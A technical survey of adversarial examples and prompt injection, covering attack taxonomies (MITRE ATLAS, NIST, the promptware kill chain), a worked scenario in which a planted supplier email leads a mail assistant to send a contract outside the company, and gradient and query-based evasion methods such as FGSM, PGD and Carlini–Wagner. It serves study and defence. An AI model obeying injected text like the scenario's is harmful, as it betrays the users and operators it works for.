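# Adversarial Examples and Prompt Injection as Ways into AI Systems

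## What it means to gain access through a model's input

A spam filter, a face-recognition lock or a mail assistant may pass some of its input to a neural network, a component that nobody programmed by hand, and the network's output then determines what the rest of the system does. Adversarial examples and prompt injection are the two main families of attack that exploit this arrangement. An attacker supplies an input that makes the network produce a wrong output, and the surrounding software acts on it, even if the software itself has no bugs. Researchers have studied adversarial examples mostly on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and prompt injection mostly on large language models, which generate text in response to text.

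The neural component of a system is the part whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network. The rest is ordinary code, and when it lets a bad input through, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and change it. A network's behaviour lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them, and a wrong answer can rarely be traced to any single one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this distinction to define the field. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the platforms that host the models to traditional cybersecurity.

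### Adversarial examples, injections and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong output, usually while a person notices nothing wrong. For a classifier f and an original input x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x), while the size of δ, by an agreed measure of distance, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Often the attacker wants a particular wrong output, as with the altered stop signs that classifiers have labelled as speed limit signs. Evasion means using such an input against a trained, deployed model. The term also covers misleading inputs that were not made by changing a legitimate one, such as a synthetic face presented to an identity check.

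Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the programmer Simon Willison, who coined it in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels from their web pages, and one hotel has put a sentence on its page that tells any assistant to rank it first. If the assistant does so, the injection has worked. Ranking hotels is the assistant's job, and no safety rule forbids putting this one first, but the instruction came from someone with no right to give it.

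That example is an indirect injection, because the attacker placed the text in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. The aim is usually to override the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts at the start of every conversation.

A jailbreak makes a model produce content that its safety training should make it withhold. For example, a chatbot refuses to tell a user how to make a nerve agent, but supplies the method when the user asks for it as a scene in a novel. No third party has inserted text into the conversation. The problem is that the user, whom the chatbot is supposed to serve, asked for something harmful.

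People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking because one message can do both. An email may contain an instruction that the model should not follow, along with framing that persuades the model not to refuse it. Sources also define jailbreaks differently. Vassilev and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, so the attacker is always the user, whereas Brodt and colleagues allow a jailbreak to arrive inside a planted document.

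### Initial access in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams describe an intrusion as a series of stages, and much of their shared vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour run by the US non-profit MITRE. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal at a given stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Initial Access is the tactic of getting a first foothold inside the target, for example through a stolen password, a phishing email, or a flaw in an internet-facing web server. The earlier stages are preparation, and most of the later ones depend on this foothold.

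MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the sister catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Its July 2026 edition has sixteen tactics, fourteen of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. One of the other two is AI Model Access, which covers any way of getting inputs to a model, including using a product that contains one. Someone with an ordinary chatbot account therefore has model access without having broken into anything. Initial Access still means gaining a foothold in a system, which may be a network, a phone or a sensor.

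Adversarial examples fall under a technique named "Evade AI Model" (T0015). PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue, lists it under three tactics: Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. All three make sense because what an attacker gains from a misclassification depends on what the classifier was guarding. An attacker who fools a face-recognition lock can open the door, while one who fools a malware scanner stays hidden but has to get in by another route. If the classifier guards nothing, the harm is the wrong label itself. For example, MITRE lists under Impact a case in which researchers took the models out of the Google Photos app and noted that adversarial inputs could then degrade its face and object detection.

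"LLM Prompt Injection" (T0051) appears under Execution in insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, another copy of the catalogue entry, and in case studies in the July 2026 file. Yet the technique's description calls injection a possible "initial access vector to the LLM" that gives the adversary a foothold. Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS*, an undated newsletter, names prompt injection among the catalogue's examples of Initial Access, so an earlier edition probably filed it there.

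In October 2025 MITRE added a technique that may explain the change, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application" (T0093). It covers planting text where an AI system will later read it, such as a mailbox, a shared drive, or a service desk's ticket queue. Case studies list it under Initial Access. The description also fits Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold, since the planted text may stay on the victim's system for a long time and affect several users. ATLAS now has one entry for planting the text and another for its effect on the model.

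This division is useful to defenders because the people who run the mail gateway can act on delivery, while the people who build the assistant have to deal with what happens when the model processes the message. Direct injection fits the division less well. In one case study, researchers typed an injection into the chat window of an agent (a language model connected to tools it can act with) and ran their own code on the host machine. MITRE records model access, execution, privilege escalation and impact for this case, but no Initial Access step, although the researchers clearly gained access. The word "execution" is also slightly inexact, because the tactic's definition refers to adversary-controlled code, and a sentence in an email is code only in the sense that the model may act on it.

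### Injection as the way in

Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection as the first stage of an attack, initial access. They argue that attacks on language-model applications have come to resemble malware, and they call them promptware. They divide them into the seven stages of a "kill chain", the security term for the stages an attack passes through. The stages after initial access are privilege escalation (jailbreaking), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement (spreading to other systems or users) and actions on the objective.

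Initial access starts when the attacker acts to plant the prompt, for instance by sending a calendar invitation, and ends once the text is in the model's context window, the text the model processes at one time. Because a language model has no administrator account to take over, privilege here means what the model can do but refuses to do, either because of its training or because the system prompt forbids it. The second stage, a jailbreak, removes that refusal. If the attacker wants only something the model routinely does, no jailbreak is needed and access alone may be enough.

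Reconnaissance comes third in this scheme, whereas classic kill chains put it before the break-in, because the injected prompt itself carries it out after arriving. This change in order is a fair argument for treating injection as access, since much of what an intruder normally does after breaking in now happens after text has reached the context window. The paper also objects to the comparison with SQL injection. It grants that both attacks arise from a failure to keep commands apart from data, but an SQL attack usually stays inside the database, while a prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to access.

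Their evidence that the later stages matter comes from 36 studies and incidents. It is unclear how many of these crossed four or more stages, since the abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15. By either figure, a good share of the documented attacks did much more than manipulate a reply. But the authors chose prominent cases, so the share is weak evidence about injections in general. They also concede that attackers skip and merge stages, and offer the chain only as an aid to thinking.

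Two later papers take up the kill chain and separate access from the wording of the prompt. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks an injection into components and matches initial access to the delivery vector (direct or indirect) and the channel that carries the text. Delivery is separate from the body of the prompt, so the same wording can arrive by email or on a web page. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of injection techniques, also excludes the delivery channel and most of the later stages of the chain from its classes. On this view, clever phrasing is not a means of access, and even a thorough study of phrasings may not show whether an outsider could get any of them to the model.

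### The NIST classes

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the point in the model's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can do. The taxonomy has no access stage. Three of the goals are familiar from computer security. An availability breakdown stops the system from serving its users, an integrity violation makes it produce what the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise makes it leak information it should protect. For generative models they add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

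NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies evasion as an integrity violation. It lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and direct prompt injection under those three plus misuse. A June 2025 note on the document's publication page reports an error on the page where the index of classes begins, but the body of the document supports these classifications.

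Sorting attacks by goal works equally well for a doctored road sign and a doctored email, which is a large advantage. It also suits experimenters, who must define success before they can report how often an attack succeeds. It is less useful to a security team reconstructing a break-in, because the label "integrity violation" describes what went wrong but not when the attacker got in, by which route, or which control should have stopped the attack.

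### What the attacker knows and controls

In the white-box setting, an attacker holds the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input will shift the output. Vassilev and colleagues define this setting as full knowledge of the training data, the architecture, the training settings and any defences. Few outsiders know all of that, but evaluators assume they do because a defence that survives the best-informed attacker should survive the others. Outsiders can sometimes get the weights, since some developers publish them, and the Google Photos researchers recovered theirs from files on the phone.

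Without the weights, an attacker may still be able to send inputs and study the replies. Some services return scores, such as 71 per cent "spam" and 29 per cent "legitimate". Scores help a great deal, because the attacker can see that a change lowering the spam score from 71 to 68 is progress even though the verdict stays the same. Other services return only the label, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change helped until the label flips. Both are black-box settings, which Vassilev and colleagues consider the most practical because they require only the interface open to any customer. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. A black-box attacker can also develop an attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in the attacker fully controls, and hope that it works on the target.

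The last kind of attacker may have no account with the service and see no output. They control only a document that the model will read later, such as a web page, a shared file or an email. NIST calls this resource control. It is the weakest position for computing a finely tuned perturbation, but it can be the strongest for injection. The model reads the document while working for the victim, with the victim's permissions, and one planted page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. How much attackers know is therefore a poor guide to the harm they can do.

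### A mail assistant in four steps

An employee might use a language model as a mail assistant that can search the mailbox, open attachments and send messages. An outsider could then send an email that looks like a supplier's enquiry but includes a passage asking the assistant to send a certain contract to an outside address.

The first step is delivery, which happens before the language model runs. The message has to get past the spam filter, and if the filter is itself a neural classifier, the attacker may need an evasion attack, so a single intrusion can involve both families of attack. The second step is reading, perhaps days later, when the employee asks for a summary of supplier mail and the application copies the message into the context window beside her request. The third step is acceptance, in which the model treats the passage as an instruction and generates a request to the mail-sending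 tool. If it had treated the passage as more text to summarise, the attack would have ended there. The fourth step is action, in which the application carries out the request and sends the contract outside the company.

A MITRE case study of a broadly similar attack, a research attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, shows how ATLAS classifies most of the steps. The NIST column below applies the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, who do not themselves divide an attack this way.

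| Step | ATLAS tactic | Promptware kill chain | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Initial Access; storage for later retrieval is Persistence | Initial access begins | The attacker uses resource control |
| Reading | Execution, if the text triggers the injection | Initial access is complete | No violation yet |
| Acceptance | Still Execution | Privilege escalation, if the model would otherwise refuse | Integrity violation |
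| Action | Collection, Exfiltration or another tactic, according to what the tool does | Actions on the objective | Privacy compromise |

The attack on the model depends on whether the model follows a stranger's text at the third step, but the kill chain has no stage for this. Initial access is already over, and privilege escalation never happens because sending a contract is an ordinary request that needs no jailbreak.

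The differences are clearest when an attack stalls. If the employee never asks about supplier mail, the model never reads the message in the inbox. Under ATLAS, delivering it still counts as an Initial Access technique, but the kill chain's first stage is unfinished and nothing has been violated in NIST's terms. If the assistant reads the passage and summarises it like any other, the attacker has gained access under the kill chain, even though the system has behaved as its owner wished. Someone guarding a mailbox has good reason to count delivery as access, because it is the last point at which they can stop the message without relying on the model. But if access means influence over what the system does, the attacker has none until the third step.

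## How adversarial examples are computed

Spammers were evading learned filters well before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces research on the problem to 2004 and to linear spam filters, which an attacker could fool with a few well-chosen changes to an email. Current methods date back to two 2013 papers, one on malware and one on images, that treated the search for a misleading input as an optimisation problem and solved it using gradients. A gradient lists how fast the model's output changes as each input value changes.

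In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper reposted in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from legitimate ones. Such a classifier computes a score for each file and labels the file malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file and looks for the version with the lowest score within a maximum distance of the original. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves back to the maximum distance if the step went past it, and repeats until the score stops falling. The classifiers counted about 100 keywords in each file. The attack could only add keywords, because deleting an object can corrupt a PDF, but five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

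Neural networks looked much safer in this test because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped almost as soon as it began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the search could continue, and it evaded the networks too. Later researchers also wrongly took a stalled attack as evidence that a model was secure.

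The image paper gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's error on the label l. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly, so the effect of a change evidently depends on its direction as well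 as its size.

### The optimisation problem

Most later work fixes the budget and looks for the most harmful change within it. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a model with weights θ is about an input x whose true label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attack leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

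If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the attack instead lowers the loss for that label. Szegedy and colleagues' version has a different purpose, which is to find how large a change an attacker needs.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each colour value in an image may change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

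L-infinity and L2 can give different answers about which of two changes is bigger. CIFAR-10 is a common test set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 1.74. Moving one value from its minimum to its maximum gives 1 by either measure. The second change is smaller by L2 but about 32 times larger by L-infinity. A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and concede that none matches human perception perfectly.

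### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the basic mechanism. It computes a score w · x + b, where w contains a weight for each input value, and the sign of the score decides the class. Adding a change δ to the input changes the score by w · δ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, under an L-infinity budget of ε, the score rises most when every input value moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The small effects then add up, and the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of input values.

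If a classifier's weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, the score of a CIFAR-10 image moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, though no pixel value changes by more than about 3 per cent of its range. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, an image with a score of 0.5 (62 per cent for the correct class) can fall to −0.46 (39 per cent) and change label, while an image with a score of 5 would keep its label.

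Random changes of the same size barely move the score because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01 and the sign of each change is chosen by coin toss, the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly 1/55 as much as under attack. The gap grows with the number of inputs. An image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and with the same average weight the attack would move the score by 84. In practice, models with more weights may well have smaller ones, so this calculation illustrates the formula and doesn't predict the result for any real model.

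### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but near a given image its gradient can play the same part. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it were linear around x and applies the rule from the previous example:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true label, and works backwards through the layers to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. This is backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, carried one step further back to the input. The attacker uses only the sign of each derivative, raising a pixel by ε if that would increase the loss and lowering it by ε otherwise.

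The method is faster than L-BFGS because it needs one gradient instead of many. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9 per cent. A maxout network, a deep design of the time, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. This ε is a quarter of the full range of brightness, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white.

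For a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change possible. For a deep network, it relies on the gradient at x staying informative over the whole distance ε, but the gradient often does not. Carlini and Wagner tried to make a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, assign a randomly chosen wrong label to each image. FGSM succeeded on 2 per cent of images. An iterative version, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, succeeded on 99 per cent.

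### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterative version the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update rule is:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region after each step. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel to its permitted range. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. A random start puts the pixel at 105. Two upward steps would take it to 109, outside the range from 92 to 108, so the projection sets it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come down again, whereas FGSM sets each pixel's direction only once.

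PGD starts from a random point because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and a search that climbs from one point may get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at those peaks was very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They concede that their experiments do not rule out an isolated higher peak.

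### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the question of the smallest sufficient change and redesigned the objective. For a target label t, their L2 attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The expression inside f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Once the target's logit exceeds all the others by κ, f stops falling and the optimiser can only reduce the size of the change. Setting κ to zero gives an image just across the decision boundary, and raising it gives one that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

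The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays at the original image, and if it is too large, the size of the change has almost no effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner look for a small value that still works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep pixels valid without clipping, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w.

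They chose this objective after testing seven candidates. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one earlier papers had mostly recommended, performed worst, leading to changes up to about three times as large as those from the best candidate. On ImageNet, their attack needed an average L2 change of 0.32 to produce any wrong label, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, the best earlier L2 method. It was also 10 to 100 times slower than most of its predecessors, but still took only minutes per image.

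The attack mattered most because it broke defensive distillation, then a leading defence. Distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it had cut the success of known attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner found that it did so by inflating the logits, whose average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. With logits that large, the output probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and attacks that follow the gradient make no progress. Their attack avoids this problem by using the logits directly, and it succeeded on every image with changes only slightly larger than those needed on an undefended network.

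### Why such inputs exist

The attacks work even though researchers still disagree about what causes the weakness they exploit. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. However, when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the model gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches, and the logits changed nearly linearly.

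They concluded that networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear, so small effects add up as in the linear example. They granted that this does not explain every mistake. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted". Carlini and Wagner found some support for it. Along the straight path from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

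A more direct test counted against the linear explanation. Networks built from common components are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and behave linearly within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed these regions exactly along chosen lines. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the strict form, but it is consistent with the looser claim that many small effects add up in one direction, because the loss can keep rising along a path even if its slope changes slightly at many boundaries.

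#### Predictive features that people do not use

Linearity explains how a network adds up evidence, but not why that evidence is so easy to fake. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the cause to the data. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for each input. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture that nobody notices might help to recognise photographs of cats, although a small change can reverse it. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use such features along with ears and tails.

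Their main experiment tests this with a dataset that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They took each training image, say a dog, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a randomly chosen class, say a cat, and relabelled the image "cat". They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs, where it reached good accuracy. The new labels were random, so the visible dogs could not have taught the network anything about cats. It must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to real cats.

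In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features by generating images that kept only the features a robust network responds to. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used an ordinary network to guide the procedure instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because changing the supposed cause produced the predicted effect. It does not show that fragile features are the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a network learns nothing that generalizes. The datasets also depend on features that supervised networks had already picked out, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust ones are real features. A pattern that helps one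 kind of training may be partly a product of that training.

#### High-dimensional geometry

Other arguments don't depend on assumptions about how networks learn. In high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set of reasonable size. This is called concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) formalizes it by considering the share of a space that lies further than ε from any set filling at least half of that space. On a high-dimensional sphere, this share shrinks exponentially as ε grows.

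Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this to a classifier's mistakes. On a simple synthetic dataset, they proved an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, which depends on the error rate but not on the model. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.042, however the errors are arranged. Two randomly chosen points are about 1.41 apart. Doubling the distance to the nearest error would require an error rate below two in a million. Their trained networks came close to the limit, so on that dataset the only way to become much more robust was to make far fewer mistakes.

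Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Mądry and colleagues' figures for MNIST support this view. An ordinarily trained network classified 99.2 per cent of clean digits correctly but only 6.4 per cent after FGSM with a budget of 0.3. A network trained on adversarial examples scored 98.8 per cent on clean digits and 95.6 per cent under the same attack. The second network was far more robust despite making slightly more errors on clean digits, so the error rate alone does not determine robustness. Ordinary networks on real images are probably much less robust than the geometry allows.

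*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives an account that fits real images better. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training examples all lie on this sheet and determine the classifier's behaviour there, but an attacker can leave the sheet in many directions, where the training data had almost no influence on the classifier's answer. Biggio and colleagues had encountered the same empty regions in 2013, as places their search could enter without any assurance of success.

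#### Crowded representations

One possible cause of adversarial examples, studied in recent work, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If three feature directions lie in a plane at equal angles, moving the network's internal state one unit along one of them lowers its reading of each of the others by half a unit. An attacker can therefore shift an important feature by slightly changing others that seem unrelated to it.

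Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed the superposition. In ResNet18, a realistic image classifier, they report only that training for robustness changed the superposition, so their evidence that superposition causes vulnerability comes from the toy models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents this as an addition to the older explanations.

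*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features. Training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features share the same space and they overlap less. The dropped features had, on average, interfered with others more than the features it kept. If this also holds for large models, superposition and non-robust features describe largely the same weakness.

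### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

To compare models, researchers need a number for how well each one withstands attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change:

robust accuracy at ε = the share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can try every δ, and for large networks it is hard to prove that none works, so papers usually report accuracy under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, because a better attack might break inputs that survived. Mądry and colleagues' results for one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on adversarial examples, show how much the choice of attack matters. The budget is 8/255 throughout.

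| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, optimised with PGD, 30 steps | 46.8% |

Testing this network only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten points. Mądry and colleagues cite a worse case, an earlier defence that reported 70 per cent accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 0.7, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

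Robustness figures from different papers were not comparable when the people proposing each defence also chose the attack, its step size and its number of steps. To remove that choice, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with the same settings for all models, datasets and norms. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, as distillation roughly did. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so flat gradients cannot stop it.

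An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This is stricter than using the best single attack, because two attacks may each succeed on 40 per cent of the images but not on the same ones. Croce and Hein found models on which some of the four attacks failed dramatically, but at least one always worked well.

Two papers' AutoAttack figures can be compared if they use the same dataset, norm and ε. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes such comparisons, and by 2022 it covered more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The second figure is necessary because AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of a particular defence,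 can sometimes succeed on inputs where all four fail.

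## Evading classifiers already in service

Attackers seldom have a commercial classifier's weights, so they can't directly use the gradient methods described above. They can instead query the service and, with enough answers, use those in place of the gradient. Another common method is to compute the attack on a surrogate model. Outside the laboratory, the altered input must also work under practical constraints. For example, a printed pattern must still fool the classifier when seen through a camera, and an altered malicious file must still run.

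### Attacks by query

The obvious way to find a gradient without the weights is to change one pixel slightly, see how the score moves, and repeat for every other pixel. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a single gradient would take more than a quarter of a million queries, and an iterative attack needs many gradients. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, get a rough gradient from far fewer queries with natural evolution strategies (NES), which disturb the whole image at once:

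estimated gradient = (1 / σn) × the sum of δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ) over n queries

Each δᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ sets its strength, and F is the score of the class the attacker wants. Each pattern is paired with its negative. If the wanted class scores 0.30 with a pattern and 0.26 with its negative, the pattern points roughly in a direction that raises the score, and it enters the sum with a weight proportional to the difference. If the two scores are equal, the pair cancels out. The attacker then takes a projected gradient step using the sign of the estimate, and estimates again. Errors in one estimate matter little because later steps can correct them. The paper reports that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients.

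Random search does not use the gradient. Square Attack, part of AutoAttack, shifts the colours inside a randomly placed square as far as the perturbation budget allows and keeps the change if the classifier's score moves closer to a misclassification. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

Both methods need a score for the class of interest, but many services report only their top answer. An attacker who wants a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" learns nothing at first, because "cat" does not appear in the reply. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues therefore start with a photograph of a cat. Their attack repeatedly moves every pixel a little closer to the dog photograph and adjusts the image to raise the "cat" score, keeping "cat" as the top answer throughout. It stops when every pixel is within ε of its value in the dog photograph.

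If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to construct a score. The attacker adds random noise to the current image many times and counts how often the classifier still labels it "cat". An image well inside the "cat" region keeps its label under most noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so the fraction of noisy copies still labeled "cat" works as a score. But each estimate of the score takes many queries.

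The paper tested all three versions on an ImageNet network, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's medians. The cost is based on the paper's quoted price for a commercial image-moderation service, $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, and the time assumes a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

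| What the service returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 | 12 days |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 | 50 days |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 | 7.4 years |

At these prices a determined attacker could afford even the label-only attack. The daily query limit is a larger obstacle, especially when the service also hides its scores, which raises the number of queries needed more than 200-fold. An attacker can spread the queries over a hundred accounts and finish in 27 days, but a hundred accounts sending near-copies of one picture are easier to notice than one. The model may also change in the meantime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends regular retraining partly for this reason, since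 an attack is less useful once the model it was built for has been replaced.

Two well-known attacks were designed for services that return only a label. The Boundary Attack of 2018 begins with an image that already has the wrong label. It takes a small random step sideways and another towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. It gradually moves along the decision boundary towards the original. HopSkipJump chooses its direction more carefully, by adding many random patterns to an image at the boundary and comparing those that keep the wrong label with those that restore the correct one. This shows roughly which way the boundary faces. The attack jumps in that direction, then returns to the boundary by binary search along the line to the original. Both attacks stay near the boundary because small changes flip the label only there.

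Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used these methods in a successful targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The service published no list of its classes and returned at most ten of them, with confidence scores that did not add up to one.

### Attacks through a camera

A perturbation computed for one digital image depends on exact pixel values. If someone prints it and photographs it from a slightly different angle, the pattern lands on different pixels with different colours, and its effect may vanish. Expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising for many views together:

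maximise the average of log P(target class | t(x + δ)) over transformations t drawn from T

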